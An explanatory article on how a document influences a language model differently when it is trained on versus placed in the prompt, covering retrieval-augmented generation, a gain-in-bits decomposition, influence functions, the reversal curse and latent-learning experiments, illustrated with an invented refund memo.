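# Data that matters at inference time: how retrieved and in-context material shapes language model behaviour

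## Two ways data reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates the probability of each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce an answer by choosing a probable next token, adding it to the text and repeating this until the answer is complete.

A document can influence a language model's answer in two ways. The developer may have trained the model on it months earlier, along with a great many other documents, or it may be in the prompt, which the model reads while it answers. These often have different effects, even though the model has processed the document in both cases. Some documents change an answer a great deal when they are in the prompt but hardly at all when they are in the training set.

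### Training and weights

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates a step of training with a text that begins "Mary had". The model receives "Mary" and predicts the next word. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "had" more probable in that position. The model then receives "Mary had", and the cycle repeats.

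Those numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. In the simplest version of the procedure, each weight *w* changes as follows:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* = −log *p*(correct next token)

*L*, the loss, is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. The derivative shows which way to move the weight to reduce the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number because the model uses the same weights for every text in the training set, and a large change to fit one sentence would worsen its predictions for others. As OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, the finished model contains no stored copies of its training data, only weights that training has shifted slightly to reflect patterns. A model can still reproduce a text that appeared many times in its training data, but only because many small shifts added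 up.

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns from a huge, general collection of text. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* describes fine-tuning as more of the same kind of training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico shows why developers add this later training by comparing how two versions of one model respond to the same message, in which someone overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The version with only pretraining treats the message as text to continue, while the version that also had fine-tuning and training on human feedback behaves like an assistant.

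A language model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they stay fixed during inference, when the model is run to get answers. Its trained knowledge, called "parametric knowledge" in the research literature, is what it can state without relevant text in the prompt. This knowledge has a cutoff date, which Anthropic's *Models overview* gives as June 2026 for every current Claude model. Any later information has to come in through the prompt.

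### What is in the context

The context is all the text that a model reads when it produces an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the large body of text used in training. The context window is the maximum size of the context, which is a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models.

Users of a chatbot see only part of what fills this window. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives an illustrative session with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in which a user asks for a repair to a login fault:

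| Part of the context | Tokens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions on behaviour and tools) | 4,200 | Anthropic |
| Project instructions | 1,800 | A file in the project |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 680 | The model, in past sessions |
| Skills, personal preferences, computer details, tool names | 1,170 | Loaded automatically |
| The user's request | 45 | The user |
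| Four program files | 6,900 | Opened by the model as it works |
| Output of the test suite | 1,200 | A tool |

The model's context already holds 7,850 tokens before the user types a word. The user's request makes up well under 1% of the model's input when it starts work.

Many products have a feature called "memory", which keeps notes from earlier sessions in an ordinary file and loads the beginning of that file into the context each session. This does not change the model's weights. When a long conversation nears the context limit, the software can also replace its earlier parts with a summary, after which the model no longer sees the original text of those parts.

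Developers often add worked examples to the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain three customer complaints, each labelled with the right category, and a fourth without a label, which the model then supplies. This is called in-context learning, a change in the model's answers that comes from examples or facts in the context, with no change to the weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Brown and colleagues, who in 2020 defined it as the ability to infer and perform a new task from the context alone, by drawing on knowledge from pretraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the same paper, describes the examples as activating the right part of the knowledge already in the weights. That description fits the complaints example better than it fits a prompt full of new facts, because the weights don't contain those facts.

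### How attention makes the context available

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful at the current position, the key at an earlier position represents what information is available there, and the value is the information itself. The network compares the current query with the key at every position up to that point, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to combine the values. A transformer does this many times in components called attention heads, and different heads can copy different information forward. This allows a name on the first page of a prompt to directly affect a token on the fiftieth.

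The keys and values form a temporary record of the prompt, called the key–value cache. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) uses this cache to contrast the two ways a pretrained model can hold new data, in a state computed afresh from the context or in its weights. The cache has separate entries for every token of the document, and the model can use them once it has the question. Training must instead encode the document in weights shared with every other document, before the question is known.

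A model that can consult every token in its context may still use some of them poorly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that the number of token pairs a model must relate grows with the square of the context length, and that models recall details less accurately as the context fills up.

### One memo, trained on and then retrieved

Suppose that a tile wholesaler sends its staff a memo on 14 September 2026 that says, "From 1 October, Ines Novak approves refunds above £500." In November an employee asks the company's chatbot, "A customer wants £620 back. Who has to sign?" The memo is private and was written after the June cutoff, so the model cannot have learned the answer in pretraining.

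The company could fine-tune a model on the memo. The training software would go through the sentence token by token, making "Novak" more probable after "Ines" and "refunds" more probable after "approves". With enough repetitions, the model would complete the sentence correctly from its first few words. But no step of this training would involve a question that gives £620 and asks for a name. The model might still answer that question, particularly if the company also trained it on many rewordings of the memo, but its ability to complete the sentence is only weak evidence that it will.

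Fine-tuning also has practical drawbacks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, note that it requires access to the weights, which the makers of many commercial models do not give, and that it can damage abilities the model already had. The company also has to train the model again if Novak changes jobs in January.

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, a term that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. The system searches a collection for relevant passages and puts them in the context before the model answers. For the memo it would work like this:

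1. **Index.** Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the company's documents into short chunks. An embedding model, a separate network, converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software stores the vectors in an index.
2. **Query.** The same embedding model converts the employee's question into a vector. Some systems have a language model rewrite the question beforehand, because people seldom phrase a question the way a document phrases the answer.
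3. **Search.** The system finds the chunks whose vectors are most similar to that of the question. The memo and the question have no word in common, so a search by keyword alone would miss the match, while a comparison of meanings can connect "wants £620 back" with "refunds". Keyword search is the safer choice for names and product codes, and many systems therefore run both and merge the results.
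4. **Ranking.** A second, more careful comparison puts the candidates in order, and the system can drop the weak ones. Last year's refund policy may well be among the candidates, with the name of Novak's predecessor in it.
5. **Insertion.** The system places the remaining chunks in the prompt next to the question.
6. **Answer.** The model reads the prompt and produces its reply.

Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard the search as the main decision in the procedure because it determines which parts of the collection the model can use. If the search returns only last year's policy, even a capable model will probably give the wrong name. In newer systems, the model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, and it can search again if the results look poor. Tang and colleagues call this agentic retrieval.

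If the search succeeds, the context contains both the rule and the question. The memo supplies a name and a threshold. Everything else comes from the weights, including the English language, the fact that £620 is more than £500, and the knowledge that whoever approves a refund is the person who signs. The prompt therefore does not replace training, since a poorly trained model would get little out of the memo.

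### For which data does the difference matter?

The question is which data have a large effect in context but a small effect in training, and why. A common way to study this is to test a model closed-book, without any text that contains the answer, and then open-book, with such a text in the context. The improvement can be expressed as a gain, the number of bits by which the data raises the log-probability of the correct answer. But this improvement can have at least three causes, only one of which involves a weakness of training.

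The simplest cause is that the model never trained on the data. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CL-bench, from such material. Experts invented some of it, including the complete legal system of a fictional country, adapted some from real documents, and took the rest from specialised or very recent sources. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the accompanying text, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the text, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models have since replaced those ten, so their scores with the text are mostly of historical interest, but the result without the text shows that the experts succeeded in writing tasks that a model can rarely solve from its training alone. It does not show that training would have been a poor way to teach the same material. Testing that would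 require fine-tuning a model on the fictional laws and giving it the same cases.

More surprisingly, a model can train on data, be able to repeat it, and still fail to use it for the question at hand. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Latent learning* by training models from scratch, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. They tested latent information, which a text implies but does not state in the form that a later question requires. The models could recall the relevant facts, and could draw the necessary inference when those facts were in context. Without the facts in context, they mostly failed, for instance when a question reversed the direction of a relation they had learned. The data had reached the weights, but not in a form the models could use for these questions. The paper's claim is limited to specific information that later becomes relevant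 to a sufficiently different task. Training is still good at combining many experiences into broad skills.

Some text in a prompt improves a model's answers even though it contains no information about what the answer is. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that worked examples help even when their labels are random. Chlon and Huang explain this as a correction of the model's starting expectations. The examples establish the subject area, the set of permitted answers and the layout, so a model that was spreading its probability over many kinds of continuation concentrates it on the right kind. They also prove that, on average, a context with no information about the question can do no more than make this correction. Fine-tuning can make the same correction, as the two versions of the model on the New Mexico page illustrate. An improvement of this kind is therefore little evidence about whether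 facts are more useful in the prompt than in the weights.

The wholesaler's memo could fall under any of these descriptions, depending on the model and the test. The memo is new to an off-the-shelf model. If a fine-tuned model can complete the memo's sentence but correctly answers who signs for £620 only when the memo is in its prompt, the model had the data but could not use it flexibly. If the chatbot's score improves just as much when the system inserts a memo of the same length and layout about parking spaces, the improvement came from the form of the prompt rather than from Novak's name.

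## Measuring what a piece of data is worth in training and in context

Comparing what the wholesaler's memo does in a prompt with what it does in a training set requires a unit that applies to both. The gain is such a unit. For a piece of data *D* and a correct answer *Q*, Chlon and Huang define it as:

gain = log₂ [ *p*(*Q* | *D*) / *p*₀(*Q*) ]

Here *p*₀(*Q*) is the probability that the original model answers correctly when it sees only the question. For the gain in context, *p*(*Q* | *D*) is the probability that the same model answers correctly with *D* in the prompt. For the gain from training, *p*(*Q* | *D*) is the probability that the model answers correctly after fine-tuning on *D*, again seeing only the question.

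In an invented example, the original model gives the correct answer, "Ines Novak", a probability of 0.01. Putting the memo in the prompt raises the probability to 0.90, a 90-fold increase. This is a gain of about 6.5 bits (log₂ 90), where each bit is a doubling. Fine-tuning on the memo instead raises the probability only to 0.0125, which is 1.25 times the original, or 0.3 bits. The largest possible gain here is about 6.6 bits, which would take the probability to 1. Data that make the correct answer less likely have a negative gain.

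A gain in bits can leave accuracy almost unchanged. A rise in an answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 is also worth 6.6 bits, but the model would still almost never give that answer. In one of Chlon and Huang's comparisons, TabPFN, a network that learns from table rows in its context, predicted new labels with a log loss of 0.61 bits per label, against 0.81 for XGBoost, a standard method that trained on the same rows. XGBoost predicted the right label slightly more often, but its loss was higher because its probabilities were less well calibrated.

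### The three parts of a gain

Suppose now that the wholesaler has four managers and often reassigns refunds among them, issuing a new memo each time. The memos name each manager equally often. Without a memo, the model gives each manager a probability of 1/16 and spreads the other 3/4 over answers that are never right, such as job titles.

Chlon and Huang's law splits the average gain over many such memos into three parts. The derivation needs two more probabilities. *P*\*(*Q*) is how often an answer is really correct, here 1/4 for each manager. *P*\*(*Q* | *Z*) is the probability that an ideal reader would give the answer after examining *Z*, the memory that the model has made from the memo. In context, *Z* is the key–value cache, and after fine-tuning it is the new weights. Multiplying and dividing by these two probabilities leaves the ratio inside the gain unchanged:

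*p*(*Q* | *Z*) / *p*₀(*Q*) = [ *P*\*(*Q* | *Z*) / *P*\*(*Q*) ] × [ *P*\*(*Q*) / *p*₀(*Q*) ] ÷ [ *P*\*(*Q* | *Z*) / *p*(*Q* | *Z*) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over memos and their correct answers gives the law:

expected gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The information stored is the number of bits that *Z* would give an ideal reader about the answer. Picking one of four equally likely managers takes 2 bits. Prior repair is the number of extra bits needed because of the original model's inaccurate initial probabilities, which any data could in principle correct. Raising each manager's probability from 1/16 to the true frequency of 1/4 contributes another 2 bits. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the ideal reader's. Prior repair and decoding loss are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure the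 average number of extra bits needed when using a wrong probability distribution, so neither can be negative.

Three invented cases show how the parts combine:

| What the model receives | Probability of the right name | Information stored | Prior repair | Decoding loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo, in context | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 bits |
| The memo, by fine-tuning | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 bits |
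| A list of the four managers' parking spaces, in context | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

Fine-tuning on the memo gives exactly the same gain as reading the parking list, although the list contains nothing about refunds. The fine-tuned model has learned that the answer is one of four people. Its weights also depend on which manager the memo named, but it cannot use that information to answer this question.

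The weights are credited with 2 bits that the model cannot use because the ideal reader has unlimited computing power and can extract anything that leaves a trace. Chlon and Huang point out that ordinary high-precision fine-tuning generally leaves different weights for different data, so little is lost in storage. When the context also fits in the window, the difference between the two routes is almost entirely decoding loss.

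The law is an accounting identity, so it holds for every model and task, and would hold even if training always helped more than context. It does not predict which term will be large, and calling a shortfall "decoding loss" does not explain it. Researchers can calculate the total gain from the model's own probabilities alone, but measuring the terms separately also requires the true probabilities, which they know for tasks they have designed but not for ordinary text.

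### Why examples with random labels help

Chlon and Huang use the term "prior repair" for the correction of a model's starting expectations, which is their explanation for why worked examples help even when their labels are random. In the original experiments, Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers. They used up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and put 16 worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the permitted set usually lowered performance by no more than 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the benefit of having examples remained.

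Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Providing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as providing no examples, and sometimes worse.

Under the law, the average gain from uninformative examples is at most the prior repair, because no information is stored and the decoding loss cannot be negative. This gain can still be large. For a particular film review, the true distribution puts nearly all its probability on one label, so prior repair includes getting the model to apply a skill it already has from pretraining. That agrees with Min and colleagues' interpretation that the models learned the link between reviews and labels from pretraining,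 not from the examples. But Chlon and Huang did not measure the prior repair on these datasets, so this explanation is consistent with the result but untested on it.

Min and colleagues describe later work that qualifies their finding. The averages also hide large differences between datasets, and on a set of financial news phrases one model lost nearly 14 points with random labels. Junyeob Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that systematically reversing labels substantially reduces classification performance. Frieda Rong observed in 2021 that models may rely more on correct labels in artificial tasks, where pretraining offers less help. In prompts with worked reasoning, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that reasoning taken from a different problem did significant harm, while wrong equations did less harm than one might expect. So labels can matter, especially when they contradict what the model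 would otherwise predict or when it has no other basis for a prediction. All the models in the original study are also at least four years old, and its percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Removing one part of the context

A prompt often contains many documents, and the gain of the whole prompt does not show which of them mattered. A tester can delete one part, *G*, and run the model again on the rest, *R*. The leave-one-out value of *G* is:

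log₂ [ *p*(*Q* | *R* and *G*) / *p*(*Q* | *R*) ]

The tester has to recompute the cache for everything after the deletion. Those later entries already contain information from *G*, so merely blocking attention to *G* would leave some of that information in place.

Prior repair is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of the average value. This leaves the information that *G* adds to *R*, plus any change in how well the model stores or uses what it has. Duplicates therefore look worthless. If a prompt contains the refund memo twice, deleting either copy alone changes almost nothing, though deleting both would ruin the answer.

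Deleting text can also change a prediction by changing the prompt's length or layout. Chlon and Huang therefore compare deleting relevant material with deleting irrelevant material of the same form. Their clearest result comes from a non-language network that uses a cloud of scanned points to predict which positions in space lie inside an object. Deleting the 300 points that showed a raised feature on a chair worsened predictions by 17.66 bits per question, while deleting 300 points from an unchanged part of the chair worsened them by 0.001 bits. In a network that estimates depth from photographs, removing a camera that could see the relevant surface worsened predictions by 1.62 bits, compared with 0.55 bits for a camera that could not.

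More context sometimes made predictions worse. With a basic set of points, the first network needed 4.99 bits to describe each position at the chair's feature. One patch of points showing the feature reduced this to 0.05 bits, but eight patches that missed the feature raised the number to 9.06 and left the network more confident of the wrong shape.

The language experiment used 800 factual claims, each paired with a passage of evidence. The score compared how much the passage raised the model's probability for the claim with the rise needed to reach 95%. With either Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4.1-mini, the score ranked a random supporting passage above a random insufficient one 91% of the time. Practical attribution tools also build on removing text from the context and measuring the effect.

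### Context against fine-tuning on GPT-2

Chlon and Huang also compared the two routes on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one test, the data were passages of Shakespeare, and for each question the model received eight tokens from a passage and had to predict the next 24. The table shows the loss in bits per token (lower is better), with ranges over four passages of each length.

| Passage | Training passes | In context | After fine-tuning |
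|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens, all in the window | 1 | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 |
| | 4 | 0.62–1.92 | 2.91–4.46 |
| | 16 | 0.62–1.92 | 0.23–0.36 |
| 4,096 tokens, last 960 in the window | 1 | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 |
| | 4 | 5.16–5.52 | 2.44–2.96 |
| | 16 | 5.16–5.52 | 0.30–0.39 |

Putting a short passage in context worked far better than fine-tuning on it for one pass, but after sixteen passes the model had memorised the passage and fine-tuning did better. With the long passage, fine-tuning did better for most of the comparison because most of the text didn't fit in the context window. But the questions only required the model to predict the text's own next words, as in completing the memo's sentence, and not to reason from the text, as in working out who signs for £620.

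In a different test, GPT-2 predicted new passages of Shakespeare after receiving other passages of his. Fine-tuning on those passages beat putting them in context by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, even with only four passages, all of which fitted in the window. They contained no information about the new passages beyond what Shakespeare's writing is like, so the whole gain was prior repair, and training was better at it. Since the cache had kept all four passages, the difference is also a minimum estimate of GPT-2's decoding loss in context. A third test measured such losses more directly. GPT-2 read tables of four facts containing 12 bits in total, and only 5.14 of those bits affected its answers.

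Someone choosing between the two routes can keep scoring both on fresh questions until the evidence favours one. Chlon and Huang's procedure for this picked the better route in 61,948 of 64,000 runs on GPT-2 and the worse one in 4, and it reached no decision in the rest.

Every term could be measured exactly in a tiny transformer trained on artificial regression problems with known probabilities. While the examples fitted in the model's window, putting them in context gained 2.7 to 7.0 bits more per question than fine-tuning on them. With a window of 16 examples, the gain from context levelled off at around 7 bits however many examples were available, while the gain from fine-tuning rose to 10.7 bits at 1,024 examples, close to the maximum of 11.5. The pattern was similar for predicting air pressure on aircraft wings, where a model that read earlier designs in context did better with 16 designs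 and a model trained from scratch did better with 128 or more.

In these tests, context worked best for a small amount of specific text that the model had trained on only once. Training worked best when there were many examples of one skill or style, or enough repetition for the model to memorise the data. The tests used small models, and they don't support a general rule that data is worth more in context than in training.

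### What one training example contributes

Why might a training step on the memo do so little for the question? For a single small step, a standard approximation gives the answer. If *g*(*D*) is the gradient of the memo's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to move the weights to make the memo more probable, and *g*(*Q*) is the same for the answer, then:

gain from one step ≈ η · *g*(*Q*) · *g*(*D*)

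This is the learning rate η times the dot product of the two directions, in natural-logarithm units (1.44 bits each). Learning the memo also teaches the answer if the directions point the same way, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn to recite the memo without the answer becoming any more likely. Chlon and Huang give a fact and its reversal as an example of the second case.

The same dot product is central to research on training influence, which tries to identify the training data that caused a model's behaviour. The ideal experiment is the training version of leave-one-out, in which one item is removed, the model is retrained and the results are compared. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, observes that removing one item among millions or billions generally has little effect on overall behaviour. Random variation between training runs can easily hide such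 a small effect. *OpenDataVal* (2023) describes a remedy by Feldman and Zhang, who average over many models trained with the item and many trained without it, but training that many large language models is infeasible.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. They calculate what would happen if the item *z* counted very slightly less in training, and how that would change the loss on a question *z*′:

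influence of *z* on *z*′ = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

The two outer terms are the loss gradients for the question and the training item. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data keep the weights in place, so removing one item moves them little. *H* is too large to invert for a language model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Leaving it out gives the plain dot product of the two gradients. As *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains, TracIn adds up these dot products from several points in training, and a variant called LESS compares only the gradients' directions so that long answers don't dominate.

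Even these shortcuts are expensive. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) notes that computing gradients for all the training data takes about as much compute as one pass of training, which often costs over $1 million for pretraining. By contrast, computing the exact leave-one-out value of a passage in the prompt takes one extra run of the model.

The formula behind these estimates also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training neural networks before that point. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds that each score is valid only for models close to the version it was computed on, so scores from two versions are not comparable.

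Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates against real retraining. They chose a grammatical construction or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the relevant sentences. After confirming that only the first model had learned the item, they tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but many did not contain the construction or fact. They also report an earlier result from Ruis and colleagues, who found that documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. A disagreement between training influence and value in context could therefore reflect a poor influence estimate or a real difference.

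### Whether the two measures agree

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, tested whether training examples that are valuable in context are also influential in training. Their in-context score for an example was the share of 100 test questions whose correct answer became more probable when the example came first in the prompt. They compared this score with the dot product of gradients and with the effect of taking one training step on the example. The test questions were always general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request for a poem. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-1b and the second for Llama-3.2-3B.

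| Training examples | In-context score and gradient product | In-context score and one training step | Training step and gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (same task) | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Short questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a document | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| General pretraining text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

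The two training measures agree with each other throughout. The in-context score agrees with them only when the training examples are of the same kind as the test questions. Even then, the agreement weakens as the content becomes less similar. The first version of the work, *In-Context Probing Approximates Influence Function for Data Valuation* (Jiao, Gao and Xiong, 2024), made a much broader claim, describing the in-context and training-based rankings as similar without that restriction.

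Within the same task, in-context and gradient-based scores agree well enough to be useful. Scoring the whole instruction dataset took 10 hours of GPU time in context and 90 hours with gradients. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on examples from near the top of each ranking, the models performed almost equally well, with win rates of 62.3% and 63.0% over the original model. When they used only the very top of each ranking, the gradient method had the higher win rate, 56.0% to 51.8%, but both methods did worse than with the broader selection.

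Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, chose fine-tuning data by how much each example helped with related questions when it was in the prompt. On two datasets, models fine-tuned on the best 10% beat models fine-tuned on everything in head-to-head comparisons. But four other selection methods also beat the full dataset, including one that ranks examples only by difficulty. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from discarding repetitive or poor examples, which weakens the evidence that examples useful in a prompt are also useful for training. In the opposite direction, *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* (2024) reports that training influence can help to choose examples for a prompt, but notes that a theory connecting the two is still missing.

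Nearly all of this evidence concerns examples of how to respond to instructions, where much of the value is likely to be prior repair. The refund memo is a different kind of data, and the low correlations for documents and pretraining text suggest that agreement may not extend to it. They don't settle the question, because Jiao and colleagues did not test models on what those texts said. Rank correlations also ignore size, so two measures could rank a thousand memos identically even if every memo helped twenty times as much in context as in training.

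## Inferences models draw from facts in context but not after training on them

The wholesaler's memo gives the name before the duty: "Ines Novak approves refunds above £500." The employee's question gives the duty and asks for the name. This reversal makes hardly any difference to a model when the memo is in the prompt. But a model fine-tuned on the memo can answer correctly when a question follows the memo's order and give a random answer when the order is reversed.

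### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". They had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked it questions in both directions. They also tested the reversal without fine-tuning by putting the fact in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model.

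| Order of the fact | Fine-tuned, question in the same order | Fine-tuned, question in reverse | Fact in the prompt, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The smaller GPT-3 models did almost as well with the fact in the prompt, scoring no lower than about 97%. The 50% is partly due to exact-match scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

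A model could score zero on accuracy even if it had partly learned the facts, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to names. Given a description, the models made the correct name no more probable than a random name from the same data. At most, the training taught them what kind of name to expect. Using larger models, training on more facts and adding celebrities described in both orders did not help.

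GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know how often GPT-4's training data presented parent and child in each order.

These models are now outdated. The comparison was also uneven, because the prompt contained the one relevant fact, while the fine-tuned model had trained on 90 facts.

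### The same data by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset and, separately, put the whole dataset in the model's prompt, or only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets, since those documents repeated many facts. In both cases they checked whether the model assigned the correct statement a higher probability than the wrong ones, without listing the options in the prompt.

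Most of the data used nonsense words, so that the model couldn't know the answers from pretraining. One dataset had 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different introductions, and tested the model on whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Another had 69 syllogisms. For instance, the model had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

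The largest dataset contained 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers kept the real-world structure of these categories but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". Some questions only rephrased a fact from the articles, while others reversed one fact or combined two. The hardest questions were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category. For example, a model that had read only that gruds are abmes had to infer the other properties of gruds from that fact.

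| Test | After fine-tuning | With the data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, reversed | Near 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Worse | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Above chance | Much better |
| Hierarchy: rephrased facts | Good | Somewhat better |
| Hierarchy: reversals and syllogisms | Above chance on reversals | Clearly better |
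| Hierarchy: categories with one known fact | Poor | Hardly better |

The near-zero score on the celebrities exaggerates the failure. Random guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names that had come after a description in training, which were all wrong answers. The probabilities Berglund and colleagues measured are better evidence that the model had learned nothing useful for the reverse question.

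The nonsense words probably made the advantage of context look smaller than it is. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the data in the prompt fell considerably. They also found that fine-tuning works much better if a model first writes out such inferences and the developer adds them to the training data.

### Latent learning

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" from his work with rats, and Edward Tolman later developed the idea. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty ignores the food and water it passes in a maze. If it returns when hungry, it goes quickly to the food, so it must have learned where the food was before it needed it.

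In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability when they learn through their weights. (*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) does report latent learning in language models, but it means that they improve during a training phase without rewards, which is a different claim.)

Their argument concerns a text *x*, a question *t* and the correct answer *f*(*x*, *t*). Suppose that a model trains on *x* together with *t*, and learns from other texts how to answer a different kind of question, *t*′. It then has everything it needs to work out *f*(*x*, *t*′). The claim is that training will generally not store that answer in a form the model can use when *x* is absent. For a model that has trained on "Plato taught Aristotle", this gives four predictions:

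| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three correct answers rule out the two simplest explanations for the failure, which are that the model never learned the fact and that it cannot reverse facts.

One experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. The training documents contained a codebook's definition, a message encoded with it, or both. For some codebooks, certain pairs of symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. After training, the model could recite these definitions and encode messages with the other pairs from memory. It could also encode messages with the unused pairs if the definition was in the prompt, but without it, accuracy on those messages was close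 to zero.

**Reversals.** Another model, trained from scratch on 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them, still could not reverse the remaining 200 from memory, despite the thousands of examples of reversal in its training data.

**Mazes.** The last experiment resembled the one with rats. An agent moved through mazes that each contained 20 objects, seeing only the 5 × 5 squares around it. In training it had to find 15 of the objects and passed the other five, often many times. It was then tested on finding those five. One version learned by trial and error from images, and another by imitating the best routes on maps made of text characters. Both were much worse at finding the five objects than the 15, though they sometimes came across one by exploring.

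The researchers then added what they call oracle retrieval. During both training and testing, they put at least one relevant document or earlier maze run in the model's context, usually among irrelevant ones. It is an "oracle" because it guarantees relevant material, which a real system would have to search for. With this help, the models did very well on the codebooks and reversals. The maze agents improved significantly but still failed often, perhaps because they had to turn an old route into a long series of new moves.

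Retrieval also gives a model more text to process, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers trained some models without retrieval on much larger batches of text, and others with irrelevant documents in the context. Neither change notably improved results on the codebooks or reversals where they tried it, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved documents.

Retrieval helped much less when the training data gave the model no practice in using its context. One in eight of the original reversal documents contained both a fact and its reversal, so the model could learn to predict one from the other within a single document. Without such documents, a model with oracle retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right, and it scored about 6% in the equivalent test with codebooks. Language models get a lot of this practice from ordinary text. Berglund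 and colleagues note that a document often states a fact in one order and later uses it in the other.

### Facts that models do connect after training

Training does sometimes teach a model things that its data only imply. The fine-tuned Gemini model did better than chance on reversals in the nonsense hierarchy. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the data gave it another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may fail to reverse this directly, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds.

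*Latent learning* tested this explanation with two versions of the hierarchy questions. In one, such associations pointed to the correct answer, and models without retrieval did fairly well. In the other, the wrong options came from the same branch of the hierarchy and so had similar associations. Accuracy was lower on this version, and retrieval had a clearer advantage.

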